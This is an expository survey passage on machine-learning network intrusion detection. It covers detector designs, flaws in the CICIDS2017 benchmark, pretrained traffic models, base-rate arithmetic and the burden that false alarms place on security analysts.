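The original comparison included no method this simple. It compared Kitsune with a signature engine and with other machine-learning methods that used the same 115 inputs. A good score against those could not show whether the Mirai test required 115 statistics and a set of neural networks, or just a count. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes, including a missing or weak baseline method, and found at least three of the ten in every paper.

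### Other definitions of normal

To Kitsune, traffic is normal if its statistics fit together as they did during the learning period. Other unsupervised detectors use different definitions.

An isolation forest treats traffic as normal if it lies in a crowded region of the data. It builds many trees, each of which repeatedly divides the data at a random cut-off on a randomly chosen measurement. A point far from the others takes fewer cuts to isolate than a point in a crowded region. Suppose the login server sends between 100 and 300 megabytes every night except one, when it sends 40 gigabytes. The first random cut falls between 100 and 40,000 megabytes, so it has a 99.5% chance of separating that night from the rest. The method is fast and simple, but less suited to traffic in which the measurements are all ordinary and only their order is unusual.

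Sequence models treat an expected order of events as normal. *A Protocol-Language Model for Network Intrusion (Without Deep Packet Inspection)* (2026) describes one that learns from benign traffic to predict the next packet in a flow, as a language model predicts the next word. Its anomaly score is perplexity, which measures how improbable the actual packets were under the model. If the model gave every packet a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. The threshold is the 95th percentile of benign scores, so about 5% of benign flows should trigger an alert. A second version also trains on labelled attacks, which makes it a supervised classifier.

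Graph models represent each machine as a point, with a line between each pair that communicates, and treat the usual pattern of connections as normal. *GESR* (Xu, Zhang and Ma, 2026) trains a detector by hiding details of some connections, such as the number of bytes, and having it predict them from the surrounding graph. A machine gets a high anomaly score if its connections differ from the predictions. For example, a short encrypted connection to an outside server may look like ordinary web browsing but be unusual for a machine in that position on the network.

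### Results from 2025 and 2026

Detectors trained only on benign traffic still tend to produce many false alarms. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Network Intrusion Detection using Augmented Negative Pairs* (2025) states that their false-positive rates are too high for practical use. Results from 2026 are mixed. The table gives some of them, but its rows are not directly comparable because the detectors classify different things and the datasets vary in difficulty.

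| Detector | Dataset | What it judges | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetVAD | ToN-IoT | Flows | 96.2% | 5.0% |
| Isolation forest | ToN-IoT | Flows | 90.5% | 5.9% |
| GESR | CTU-13 | Machines | 96.5% | 5% |
| GESR | CTU-13 | Machines | 3.0% | 1% |
| GESR | CIC-IDS2017 | Machines | 85.7% | 5% |
| GESR | CIC-IDS2017 | Machines | 44.6% | 1% |
| IDSForge | CIC-IDS2017 | Flows | 99.6% | 0.3% |

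GESR's results on CTU-13 depend heavily on the threshold. It detects almost everything at a false-positive rate of 5% and almost nothing at 1%. On this dataset, it scores each machine every 30 seconds, so a 5% rate on a network with 1,000 active machines would flag about 50 benign machines each time.

Like Kitsune, *NetVAD* (Fürst, Levi and Steindl, 2026) uses the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, but its autoencoder sits on top of a foundation model, a large neural network already trained on a huge amount of general network traffic. With about 1.3 billion parameters on ToN-IoT, it is far too big for a cheap router. It did modestly better than an isolation forest on that dataset. The researchers trained NetVAD only on benign traffic, but used 2,000 labelled attack flows to set its threshold, which a company may not have.

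The isolation forest did well partly because of its inputs. Fürst and colleagues report that their isolation forest had an F1 score (precision and the true-positive rate combined into one number) of 95% on ToN-IoT, while one in an earlier study scored only 13% on the same dataset. They credit the difference to how they prepared the traffic, so choosing good measurements can matter more than choosing an algorithm.

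On a second dataset, IoT-23, NetVAD had an F1 score of 70%, compared with 4.5% for the isolation forest. But it detected only 3.4% of port scans, in which an attacker tries one port after another to find out which services a machine offers. Each flow in these scans was a single packet, so simple that the autoencoder could copy it almost perfectly. An autoencoder can therefore miss an attack it has never encountered if the attack is simple enough.

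*IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest results in the table. It trains an autoencoder on benign traffic to output ranges, such as a mean packet length between 120 and 860 bytes, instead of a score. It turns these ranges into rules that Suricata can run, and raises an alert for any flow that fits none of them. It is still an anomaly detector, because its rules describe normal traffic, but an analyst can read which condition a flow violated. It also keeps separate rules for each server.

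In the same study, Kitsune's F1 score was 85% on its own data but only 55% on CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset whose original labels contain errors. Half of the test flows were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 67%. The researchers were promoting a competing system, IDSForge, and had to adapt Kitsune to new data, so Kitsune may have performed below its best. IDSForge still needs testing on large production networks and against attackers who imitate the traffic that its rules allow.

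Zhao and Hassan (2026), in *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared five newer, graph-based detectors with a simple method that uses no neural network, the kind of comparison that Kitsune originally lacked. The simple method describes each connection by 296 numbers, mostly about which machines have communicated before, and compresses these to 12. Its score is the error in reconstructing the 296 numbers from the 12. The fitted model stores about 3,800 values.

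| Dataset | Simple method | Best graph-based system |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, corrected labels | 0.980 | 0.808 |
| OpTC | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| Campus | 0.322 | 0.915 |
| LANL | 0.510 | 0.620 |

The figures are average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks attacks above benign events. The simple method scored highest on two of the four datasets, but its lead on OpTC is weak evidence that it detects attacks better. Attacks make up 97.6% of the test events there, so even random scores would give an average precision of about 0.976. The more complex systems were clearly better on Campus and LANL, but they can be much slower. The simple method took 107 seconds to run, while Pikachu, one of the graph-based systems, took 17 hours.

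No method came close to solving the false-alarm problem. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the simple method detected 94% of attack events on CIC-IDS2017, 62% on LANL, 9% on Campus and none on OpTC. At 0.1% it detected 34% on LANL and less than 4% on each of the others.

Zhao and Hassan also show how much a published result can depend on using the labelled test data to choose the threshold. Pikachu's original procedure does this, and it detected 59.6% of attack campaigns on LANL. When Zhao and Hassan fixed the threshold beforehand, Pikachu detected none.

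Most graph-based systems also have to collect a batch of traffic before they can score any of it. The median wait in these tests was 40 minutes, whereas Kitsune scores each packet on arrival. An attacker can also evade detection by adding harmless-looking connections that change the graph. On LANL, two extra connections per target were enough to hide all 352 attack connections that a system called Argus had flagged. The attacker needed access to the model's inner workings to choose the extra connections, so this is close to a worst case.

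## CICIDS2017: why high benchmark scores do not carry over

CICIDS2017 is a public recording of staged network traffic in which every flow is labeled as benign or with the name of an attack. It is a standard test for intrusion detectors and was used for both GESR and IDSForge. Papers often report accuracy near 99% on it, but models with such scores can still fail on another network or on a kind of attack missing from their training data.

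### A week of staged traffic

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity created CICIDS2017 by recording traffic on a small network that it built and attacked itself. Publishing a real company's traffic would have exposed private data, and nobody could have labeled that traffic reliably because some attacks would have gone unnoticed. *A Review of Various Datasets for Machine Learning Algorithm-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2025) reports that the recording ran from 9 a.m. on Monday, July 3, 2017, to 5 p.m. on Friday, July 7, with only normal traffic on Monday and attacks on the other four days.

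Scripts simulated 25 users. The institute first trained them on records of real people's activity, according to *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021). The attackers worked from a separate network and mostly ran automated tools. They guessed passwords, ran a botnet (a group of infected machines under one controller) and carried out several denial-of-service (DoS) attacks, which overload a server until it stops responding.

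A program called CICFlowMeter converted the packets into about 2.8 million flows, with about 80 measurements each. The institute then labelled the flows by address and time. Every flow between an attacking machine and its target during the hours of an attack got that attack's label.

### Why 99% is easy to reach

About 80% of the original flows are benign, so a model that labels every flow benign is about 80% accurate. Three attacks make up 93% of the malicious flows: a port scan, a DoS attack called Hulk, and a distributed DoS (DDoS) attack, which comes from many machines at once. A model that classified these three attacks and all benign traffic correctly but missed every other attack would be 98.6% accurate.

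Most researchers also shuffle the flows before splitting them into training and test data. An attack tool that runs for an hour produces thousands of nearly identical flows, so shuffling puts close copies of training flows in the test data. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) removed addresses, ports and times from a corrected version of the dataset, then deleted duplicate flows. Only 7,695 port-scan flows remained, compared with 159,023 in the version Engelen and colleagues published.

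Papers still cite such scores as evidence that a detector will work elsewhere. *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Intrusion Detection Framework for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports an accuracy of 98.7% on CICIDS2017 and 98.2% on NSL-KDD, an older dataset, and treats the small difference as a sign of generalisation. But good scores on both datasets don't show that a model trained on one would work on the other. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) points out that even scores on CICIDS2017 alone can be hard to compare, because researchers use different parts of it.

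### Faulty flows and labels

Engelen and colleagues read CICFlowMeter's source code and compared its output with the recorded packets. The most widespread fault they found was that the tool ended flows too early. In TCP, the protocol that carries most web and email traffic, each side sends a packet marked FIN when it has finished sending. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN, so the remaining packets, usually two, became a separate flow. These fragments make up 25.9% of the dataset. Each fragment has the same label as the connection it came from, so many flows labelled as attacks contain only the last two packets of a connection.

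Labelling by address and time caused further errors. The botnet's controller rejected about two out of three connections from the infected machines. These carried no commands but were still labelled as botnet traffic. The Hulk attack, the largest in the dataset, did not work as intended. The tool should have held connections open for about two minutes, but it requested that the server close each one.

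The researchers repaired CICFlowMeter and gave a separate label, "attempted", to attack flows in which the attacker sent no data. They then trained a random forest on the original and corrected data, counting attempted attacks as benign.

| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score, botnet | 60% | 99% |
| F1 score, password guessing on a website | 77% | 95% |
| F1 score, port scan | 99% | 97% |
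| Accuracy over all flows | 99% | 99% |

Overall accuracy was the same before and after, although the model had been very poor at recognising the botnet. It had learned from the original data to look for packets that reset a connection, so it was really detecting failed connections.

In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022), Liu, Engelen and colleagues extended the audit to CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a larger successor from the same institute. Correcting the labels makes both datasets more reliable but doesn't make the attacks more varied. Most scores are higher on the corrected CICIDS2017 than on the original.

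### Recognising an attack by the size of a web page

Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, examined more than 65 attack types in seven public datasets. They grouped flows with similar byte counts and the same destination port, then looked up an example from each group in the recorded packets to see what had happened.

Every DoS attack in CICIDS2017 requested the Apache web server's default page, so the server's replies were almost always the same size. In 97% of cases, the total was within 1% of 11,595 bytes, and no benign flow had this value. A model can find nearly all of these attacks just by flagging flows in which the server sends back about 11,595 bytes.

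How a DoS attack works does not depend on the size of the page. If an attacker floods a 50,000-byte page, the rule misses the attack. The rule may also raise a false alarm when an ordinary visitor opens the default page. Neither case occurs in the test data, so the model's score does not reflect these errors.

Flood and colleagues then tested LUCID, a neural network for detecting DDoS attacks that takes ten measurements from each of a flow's first ten packets. LUCID was 99.7% accurate on CICIDS2017, but a random forest with only three measurements (two totals of packet size and the duration) did equally well. LUCID may still be the better detector on varied traffic, but results on this dataset can't show whether it is.

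A single measurement is often enough to identify an attack in CICIDS2017. Flood and colleagues trained random forests on one measurement at a time, and for nine of the 12 attack types they could score, the best measurement gave an F1 score of at least 96%. The measurement that works can be quite arbitrary. In the 2018 dataset, the amount of data that a machine offers to accept at the start of a connection identifies the Hulk attack almost perfectly, but in CICIDS2017 a random forest using the same measurement classified no Hulk flows correctly.

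Models can also use the timing of attacks as a shortcut. Each attack in the 2018 dataset takes place within a short period, and CADE, a system for detecting unfamiliar kinds of traffic, used the time of each flow as an input when its developers tested it on that dataset. Without the time, its F1 score on one withheld attack fell from 99.99% to 5%. Labelling errors contributed to the drop. With corrected data, CADE scored above 99% on that attack even without the time, but it scored zero on another attack, password guessing.

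Flood and colleagues also reviewed 38 papers, mostly from leading conferences, that used these datasets. Few of the researchers seemed to have looked at the raw packets.

### Attacks missing from the training data

Researchers can imitate a new kind of attack by leaving a known one out of training. Zaro left out six families of attack from the corrected dataset, one at a time, and set every threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%. When all six families were in the training data, the supervised classifiers detected at least 99.9% of attacks. The table gives the true-positive rates for attacks that were left out. Botnet and web attacks have no rows of their own because they had too few flows for reliable results.

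| Attack left out | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| DDoS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all six | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 10.5% | 4.6% |

The three classifiers detected DDoS easily, probably because it resembles the DoS attacks that were still in the training data. They did much worse on port scans and password guessing. *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic* (Xu and Liu, 2025) also found that classifiers with near-perfect results on familiar attacks in CICIDS2017 missed far more of the unfamiliar ones.

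On average, the isolation forest and autoencoder did worst on new attacks, although one might expect anomaly detectors to do best on them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an attack has to look stranger than 99% of benign flows to be flagged, and many benign flows are odd. A single flow from a flood can look ordinary when only the number of flows is unusual.

IDSForge, another anomaly detector, did far better on CICIDS2017. This may be partly because it keeps a separate baseline for each server. It might also benefit from quirks of the dataset, such as the fixed reply size, since it counts an unusual reply size as an anomaly whatever the cause. Testing both kinds of detector on a network with more varied attacks would help explain the difference.

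### Other networks and later traffic

In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) trained models on one network's traffic and tested them on another's. They used UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which come from different institutions and have few attack types in common. A University of Queensland collection provides both datasets with the same set of measurements. Half the flows in each test were attacks.

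The time-to-live is a counter in each packet that starts at a value set by the sender's operating system, commonly 64 or 128, and falls by one at each router. In UNSW-NB15, different machines produced the benign and malicious traffic, so a model can use the counter to identify the machine instead of the attack. Atif and Ali were suspicious of this measurement and others, so they removed them in stages. The table shows how XGBoost performed.

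| Measurements removed | F1, same network | F1, other network | Attacks missed on the other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live | 99.7% | 4.9% | 96.6% |
| Also packet lengths | 99.7% | 2.8% | 98.5% |
| Also TCP flags and window sizes | 99.7% | 81.2% | 12.9% |

The score on the same network hardly changed, so the researchers could not have used it to tell which version would work elsewhere. Even 81.2% is a modest score, because it implies that the model flagged about 27% of benign flows, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 67%. The figure is also somewhat inflated, because Atif and Ali used results on the other network to choose which measurements to keep. RoBERTa, a language model that they trained on flow records written as text, had a false-positive rate of 78% on the other network.

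Other tests from 2026 point the same way:

- *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found a large drop in both directions between CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor, although the same institute made both.
- *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) found sharp drops between UNSW-NB15 and another dataset, TON_IoT. In one direction, a simple statistical classifier detected only 5.4% of attacks. The two datasets had just seven measurements in common, which accounts for part of the drop.
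- *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites losses of up to 30 percentage points in F1 between datasets of industrial devices.

Choosing different measurements can reduce the problem. *Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared three tools for producing flow records and found that CICFlowMeter's measurements, which mostly describe packets, carried over less well than those of Argus and Zeek, which give more information about a whole session.

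A model can also do worse on later traffic from its own network. Zaro repeated the main tests, training on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic and testing on the latest 30%. Thresholds that should have given a false-positive rate of 1% gave 1.4% to 1.6%. That drift occurred within one working week, among scripted users who never changed jobs or installed new software. A real network would probably drift much further over a year.

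Atif and Ali cite a test in which a language model's accuracy fell from 98% to 79% when researchers split the data by date, so that the later traffic contained new attacks. New attacks and drift both contribute to such a drop, and their effects are hard to separate.

### Pretrained traffic models

Several research groups have tried to compensate for the shortage of labelled traffic with pretraining, the method behind language models. The model first learns from a large amount of unlabelled traffic, for example by filling in hidden bytes, and then trains on a smaller labelled set. Some of these models reached 98% accuracy on encrypted traffic, which would be surprising because good encryption leaves no pattern in the payload to learn from.

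In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (2025), Zhao, Dettori and colleagues tested five of these models and one of their own, Pcap-Encoder. Most tasks were to identify an application or website, not an attack. In the hardest task, the model had to identify which of 120 websites a single encrypted packet belonged to.

Earlier researchers had shuffled individual packets, so packets from one conversation could end up in both the training and test data. TCP numbers the data in each conversation from a random starting point between zero and about 4.3 billion, so a model can match packets from the same conversation by their close numbers. For example, the training data might have packets numbered 3,000,001,000 and 3,000,002,400, both labelled "website 17". A test packet numbered 3,000,003,800 almost certainly comes from the same conversation, so the model can label it "website 17" without learning anything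 about the site.

Zhao and colleagues instead put each conversation entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data.

| Model | Accuracy, packets shuffled | Accuracy, conversations kept together |
|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4% | 28.0% |
| YaTC | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| NetMamba | 97.4% | 40.7% |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0% | 43.7% |
| netFound | 71.0% | 39.9% |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6% | 77.3% |

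The researchers also gave every website equally many training examples in the second test, which may explain some of the drop. But another experiment points directly to the numbering as a cause. When they kept the shuffled packets and randomised only the sequence numbers and timestamps in the test data, ET-BERT's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 19.5%.

Pretraining contributed almost nothing to ET-BERT's high score. A copy that started from random weights instead of the pretrained ones reached 97.1% on the shuffled packets.

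Simple methods did well here too. With conversations kept together, a set of decision trees using header fields chosen by experts scored an F1 of 82%, against 64% for Pcap-Encoder with its pretrained part fixed. But the trees relied heavily on internet addresses, and their score fell to 41% without them. A website's address is a legitimate clue, but it stops working when the site moves to a new one.

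These results don't rule out pretraining for network traffic. With a proper split, netFound identified the right website 90.8% of the time when classifying whole flows. But that required retraining the full model on labelled data. When the researchers kept its pretrained part fixed, its accuracy was only 28.0%.

### Sommer and Paxson's argument

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why few organisations used anomaly detectors on real networks, despite years of research and the success of machine learning in other fields. They argued that intrusion detection is unusually hard for machine learning, for reasons that a better algorithm would not remove.

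They began from the premise that machine learning is better at finding more of the same than at finding something new. An online shop can recommend products by finding customers with similar purchases, and a spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity, which is enough only if they cover nearly everything normal. The assumption that they do is the "closed world" of the title. Zaro's results support the premise well, since the classifiers did best on the withheld attack that most resembled a familiar one. But new attacks often have something in common with old ones. The random forest still caught about half of the port scans and password guessing, and on the 2018 dataset it detected 83% of withheld attacks on average.

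Errors also do more harm than in most other uses of machine learning. A shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, whereas a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can be disastrous. False alarms are a particular problem because attacks are so rare, as the arithmetic in the next section shows. This premise is sound, but it applies equally to noisy signatures, like those Teuwen and Zambon studied. If alerts took less effort to check, false alarms would do less harm for every kind of detector.

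Sommer and Paxson's third premise is that traffic varies widely, even within one network, so it is hard to find a stable definition of normal. The failures on other networks strongly support this. They are stronger evidence against a model that a vendor trains once and sells to everyone than against a detector like Kitsune, which learns a new baseline on each network. The premise is also weaker for a network of identical cameras, whose traffic varies far less than a university's.

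Someone has to work out whether an unusual flow is an attack. The audits show that researchers also have trouble interpreting results, since a classifier can be right 99% of the time for a reason nobody has noticed. Later work offers some help. IDSForge produces conditions that an analyst can read, and Engelen and colleagues could check which measurements their random forest used. After they corrected the data, the forest recognised one slow DoS attack partly by the gaps between packets, which a human analyst would also look for.

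The argument is strongest against a general detector meant to find any attack on any network. Sommer and Paxson wanted researchers to keep working on machine learning, but to choose a narrow task and understand why the detector works on it, which still seems like good advice.

### What a credible evaluation needs

A good test follows the order in which a company would use the detector. With a year of recorded traffic, researchers could train on January to March, set the threshold on benign traffic from April, and test on May to December without changing anything. They should remove duplicates and keep all traffic from one conversation or attack session on the same side of the split. If they claim that the detector finds new attacks, some attack families should appear only in the test months.

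The test should also cover several networks, including at least one that was not used to choose the measurements or settings. An anomaly detector may learn a new baseline on each network, as it would in practice, but its other settings should stay the same. The attacks should vary too. Flood and colleagues, for example, generated DoS traffic with 60 combinations of page size and connection speed, whereas CICIDS2017 has only one.

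Researchers should run a simple method, such as a packet count, a rule on one measurement or a small random forest, on the same test. If it does as well as the new detector, they should find out why before they credit the more complex design. Repeating the training several times also helps. One of Zaro's neural networks detected 88% of withheld botnet flows in one run and none in the other four, so a single run would not have shown how much the results varied.

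Researchers should report the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, with a threshold chosen before the test, because averages over all thresholds can be misleading. In Zaro's tests, XGBoost scored a random flow from a withheld port scan higher than a random benign flow 94.9% of the time, but it detected only about 10% of the scan at a false-positive rate of 1%. Even 1% is too high for many busy networks, so researchers should also report results at 0.1% or lower.

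## What false alarms cost a security operations centre

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% can mean thousands of false alarms a day on a large company's network. Staff in a security operations centre (SOC) check these alarms, and their time limits how many attacks the company catches, however many its detectors flag.

### From the sensor to the analyst

A company first decides where to place its sensors, for example at the internet gateway or on internal switches. A sensor usually works on a copy of the packets. ExtraHop, which sells network monitoring, makes the copy with either a port mirror or a tap. A port mirror is a switch setting that sends duplicate packets to the sensor, and a tap is a device installed in the cable.

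Some products can instead use the logs that a company's firewalls already keep. One of them, Palo Alto Networks' Cortex XDR, has a detector for unusually large uploads, such as the login server's 40 gigabytes at 2 a.m. Palo Alto Networks' *Large Upload (HTTPS)* (2026) lists an activation period of 14 days and a training period of 30 days for this detector. The activation period is the shortest stretch of logs a detector needs before it can raise an alert, and some detectors have to go through it again after an upgrade, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Analytics detection time intervals*. Similarly, ExtraHop's *Detections FAQ* gives 28 days for calculating a normal range, and its *Detections overview* describes baselines for groups of similar devices as well as for single ones.

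After the learning period, the detector compares new uploads with the baseline. Palo Alto Networks' *Large Upload (FTP)*, which covers a related detector, states the underlying assumption that a machine's traffic to any one destination should stay about the same over long periods. The theft from the login server and the first night of a new backup job both violate that assumption, which may be why the two detectors give their alerts a severity of only "low". In Cortex XSIAM, a related product, Palo Alto Networks also uses preset limits, which its engineers derive from malicious activity around the world rather than from the customer's own network.

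The product then groups alerts. After an upload alert, it suppresses further alerts about the same activity for a day. Many centres also collect the alerts from all their tools in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which can combine several alerts about the same machine.

Finally, an analyst triages each alert, either closing it or escalating it to a more experienced colleague. Palo Alto Networks' *Large Upload Alert* is a partly automated checklist, or playbook, for this step. It searches for similar alerts that analysts closed as false positives, looks up the user, program and destination, and blocks any address it finds to be malicious.

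Documentation like this is better evidence of how a product works than of how well it works. Palo Alto Networks writes that the activation period helps avoid false positives. This is plausible, but a customer would have to measure the false-positive rate on its own network to know how much the period helps.

### Why most alerts can be false

Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that false alarms limit an intrusion detector more than missed attacks do. He used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that flagged traffic is malicious.

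Let b be the base rate, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate. The share of all traffic that is both malicious and flagged is b × TPR. The share that is benign and flagged is (1 − b) × FPR. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

Precision = (b × TPR) / [b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR]

Suppose a company has 10 million flows a day, of which 100 are malicious, so the base rate is 0.001%. Its detector has a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 99 of the malicious flows and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 benign ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is 99/10,099, or about 1%. If each alert took ten minutes to check, a day's alerts would take nearly 1,700 hours, or a full day's work for about 210 analysts.

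For half of the alerts to be correct, the two terms in the denominator must be equal. The false-positive rate then has to be 0.99 × 0.00001 / 0.99999, or about 0.001%.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Correct alerts per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 99 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 99 | 91% |

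Catching the last malicious flow as well would hardly change these figures. A false-alarm rate of 0.001% is also very hard to achieve. Zhao and Hassan's simple method detected less than 4% of attack events on three of four datasets even at 0.1%, a rate a hundred times higher.

Axelsson's example was a small office that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. With a false-positive rate of 0.001%, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of 66%, and one that caught 70% of them would have a precision of 58%. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even the first detector's precision would fall to about 2%. He found in the few published test results that the false-positive rates of anomaly detectors were at least ten times too high, while some signature systems came close to the required rate.

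The formula is beyond dispute, but Axelsson's claim about how operators react to false alarms is less certain. He thought a precision of 50% was already too low, because operators would stop taking alarms seriously even if they had time to check them all. He had no experiments on security analysts to support this, so he relied on research from power stations, paper mills and ships.

### Grouping, combining and narrowing

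The base rate depends on what the detector classifies. Axelsson treated ten audit records as one event but acknowledged that an intruder posing as an employee could affect many more records.

Suppose the 10 million flows come from 5,000 machines, so each machine averages two false alarms a day. The 100 malicious flows belong to five attacks, each with 20 flows from a single machine. If the system alerts only on machines with at least ten flagged flows in a day, it will catch all five attacks on almost every day like this. If false alarms are random, it will wrongly flag a machine only about once every four days, and precision rises to about 96%.

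In practice, though, false alarms tend to cluster. A new backup job might produce dozens of flagged flows from one machine, just as an attack does. If the 10,000 false alarms all come from 200 such machines, analysts have 205 alerts to check instead of 10,099. This saves them much of the work, but precision is still only 2.4%. An attacker who stays below ten flagged flows a day also goes undetected.

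A second option is to combine signals. For example, a second detector that uses login records might flag 90% of malicious items and 1% of benign ones. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, alerting only when both flag an item leaves 89 correct alerts and 100 false ones, a precision of 47%. But if the same backup jobs trigger both detectors, and the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 false alarms remain and precision is under 2%.

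Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested ways of combining signals in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The simulation had 200 staff, 415,040 logged events a day and 26 types of attack. Canale measured the share of attacks each method detected when limited to ten false alarms a day. Signatures detected none within that limit. Without it, they detected 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day.

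One of the better methods keeps a risk score for each person, device or service. Each new signal raises the score according to this formula:

New risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight of the signal)

Two signals with a weight of 0.5 each produce a risk of 0.75, which is above the alert level of 0.7. The risk halves every six hours. Signals from rules that fire often count for less, because the method divides each signal's score by 1 + f/10, where f is the number of times the rule fires per day. A score of 0.8 from a rule that fires 90 times a day therefore has a weight of only 0.08. This method found 49% of attacks within the budget. In a version with tuned rules, spreading risk between linked identities, such as a person and their laptop, raised detection of attacks that crossed several systems from 62% to 81% within the same budget.

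These are best-case results, because the simulated company logs everything and can always tell which device belongs to whom. When Canale added attack types after tuning the rules, the strongest method's detection rate fell from 97% on the old types to 30% on the new ones. On a real set of login records, the methods found the attackers within the budget only once. The base rate also mattered in the simulation. With ten times as many people and ten times the traffic, one method's detection rate within the budget fell from 62% to 32%.

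A company can also narrow what it monitors. If the login server handles 10,000 flows a day and 20 of the 100 malicious ones, the original detector would raise about 20 correct alerts and 10 false ones on that server, a precision of 66%. But the company would no longer monitor the other 80 malicious flows. *How to reduce false positives across your detection stack*, by the vendor Vectra AI, states that all its methods either lower the false-alarm rate or reduce the amount of benign activity that a detector has to judge.

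Two other approaches avoid acting on every alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Researchers at Sophos, a security company, stopped using their anomaly detector to raise alerts and instead used it to find unusual commands, which a language model then labelled. The commands labelled benign gave them varied examples for training a supervised classifier, whose false-positive rate fell significantly.

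### What analysts mean by a false positive

The 99% figure that research papers often cite for false alarms comes from one analyst's remark in an interview, reported in *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022). It refers to the share of alerts that are false, which is not the same as the false-positive rate. *CORTEX* (2025), which describes a triage system unrelated to the Palo Alto Networks product, cites the figure from that paper as an empirical finding.

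Alahmadi and her colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 from seven centres, most of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. One respondent estimated that one alert in 100 was a real threat, and another estimated 50 in 200. The study can't establish a typical rate because the researchers recruited so few people, and did so through existing contacts. It is more useful for showing what the analysts meant by "false positive".

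Several analysts distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security happened, from "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detected what it was designed to detect but the activity was legitimate. For example, one centre had a signature for outdated versions of Java. Many customers knowingly ran old versions, so the signature kept raising accurate but useless alerts. The researchers concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers.

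False alarms and benign triggers need different remedies. Better rules or a better model can reduce false alarms, as tuning Snort rules did. Recognising a benign trigger often requires knowledge that isn't in the traffic. One team investigated a large flow of data to another company before discovering that the customer had just bought that company. Another spent time on a surge of unusual network messages that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about. The login server's new backup job is a similar benign trigger, and an analyst with access to the IT department's schedule could close that alert in seconds.

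Analysts also have reasons to forward alerts they doubt. Some centres monitor other companies' networks for a fee, and one engineer said analysts there are often afraid not to report something. The customer then has to deal with many of the false alarms. The interviewees had more respect for alerts that combined several sources, particularly if they had written the combination rules themselves.

### How people perform with a noisy queue

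Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested whether more false alarms make people worse at triage. They recruited 52 volunteers at a US university, mainly through computing courses and mailing lists, and excluded one who failed an attention check. Each participant judged 50 "impossible travel" alarms, in which one account logs in from two distant cities too quickly for the user to have travelled between them. Such an alarm can be false if the user was on a virtual private network, which can make a login appear to come from elsewhere.

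In one group, 25 of the alarms were true and 25 were false. In the other, 7 were true and 43 were false. (The study calls the share of alarms that are false the "false alarm rate", so its rates of 50% and 86% mean a precision of 50% and 14%.)

| Median result | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalations that were correct | 80% | 33% |
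| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in the share of true alarms escalated was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. The researchers suggest that participants who saw few true alarms had less chance to learn what one looks like, or escalated doubtful cases to be safe.

Bayes' rule may explain most of the fall in correct escalations without any change in judgement. Someone who always escalates 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones would make 20 correct and 5 wrong escalations in the first group, so 80% would be correct. In the second group, the same person would make 5.6 correct and 8.6 wrong escalations, so only 39% would be correct. The average share of all decisions that were right was almost the same in the two groups, at 75% and 76%, which fits this explanation. The extra time is harder to explain, although false alarms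 might take longer to check.

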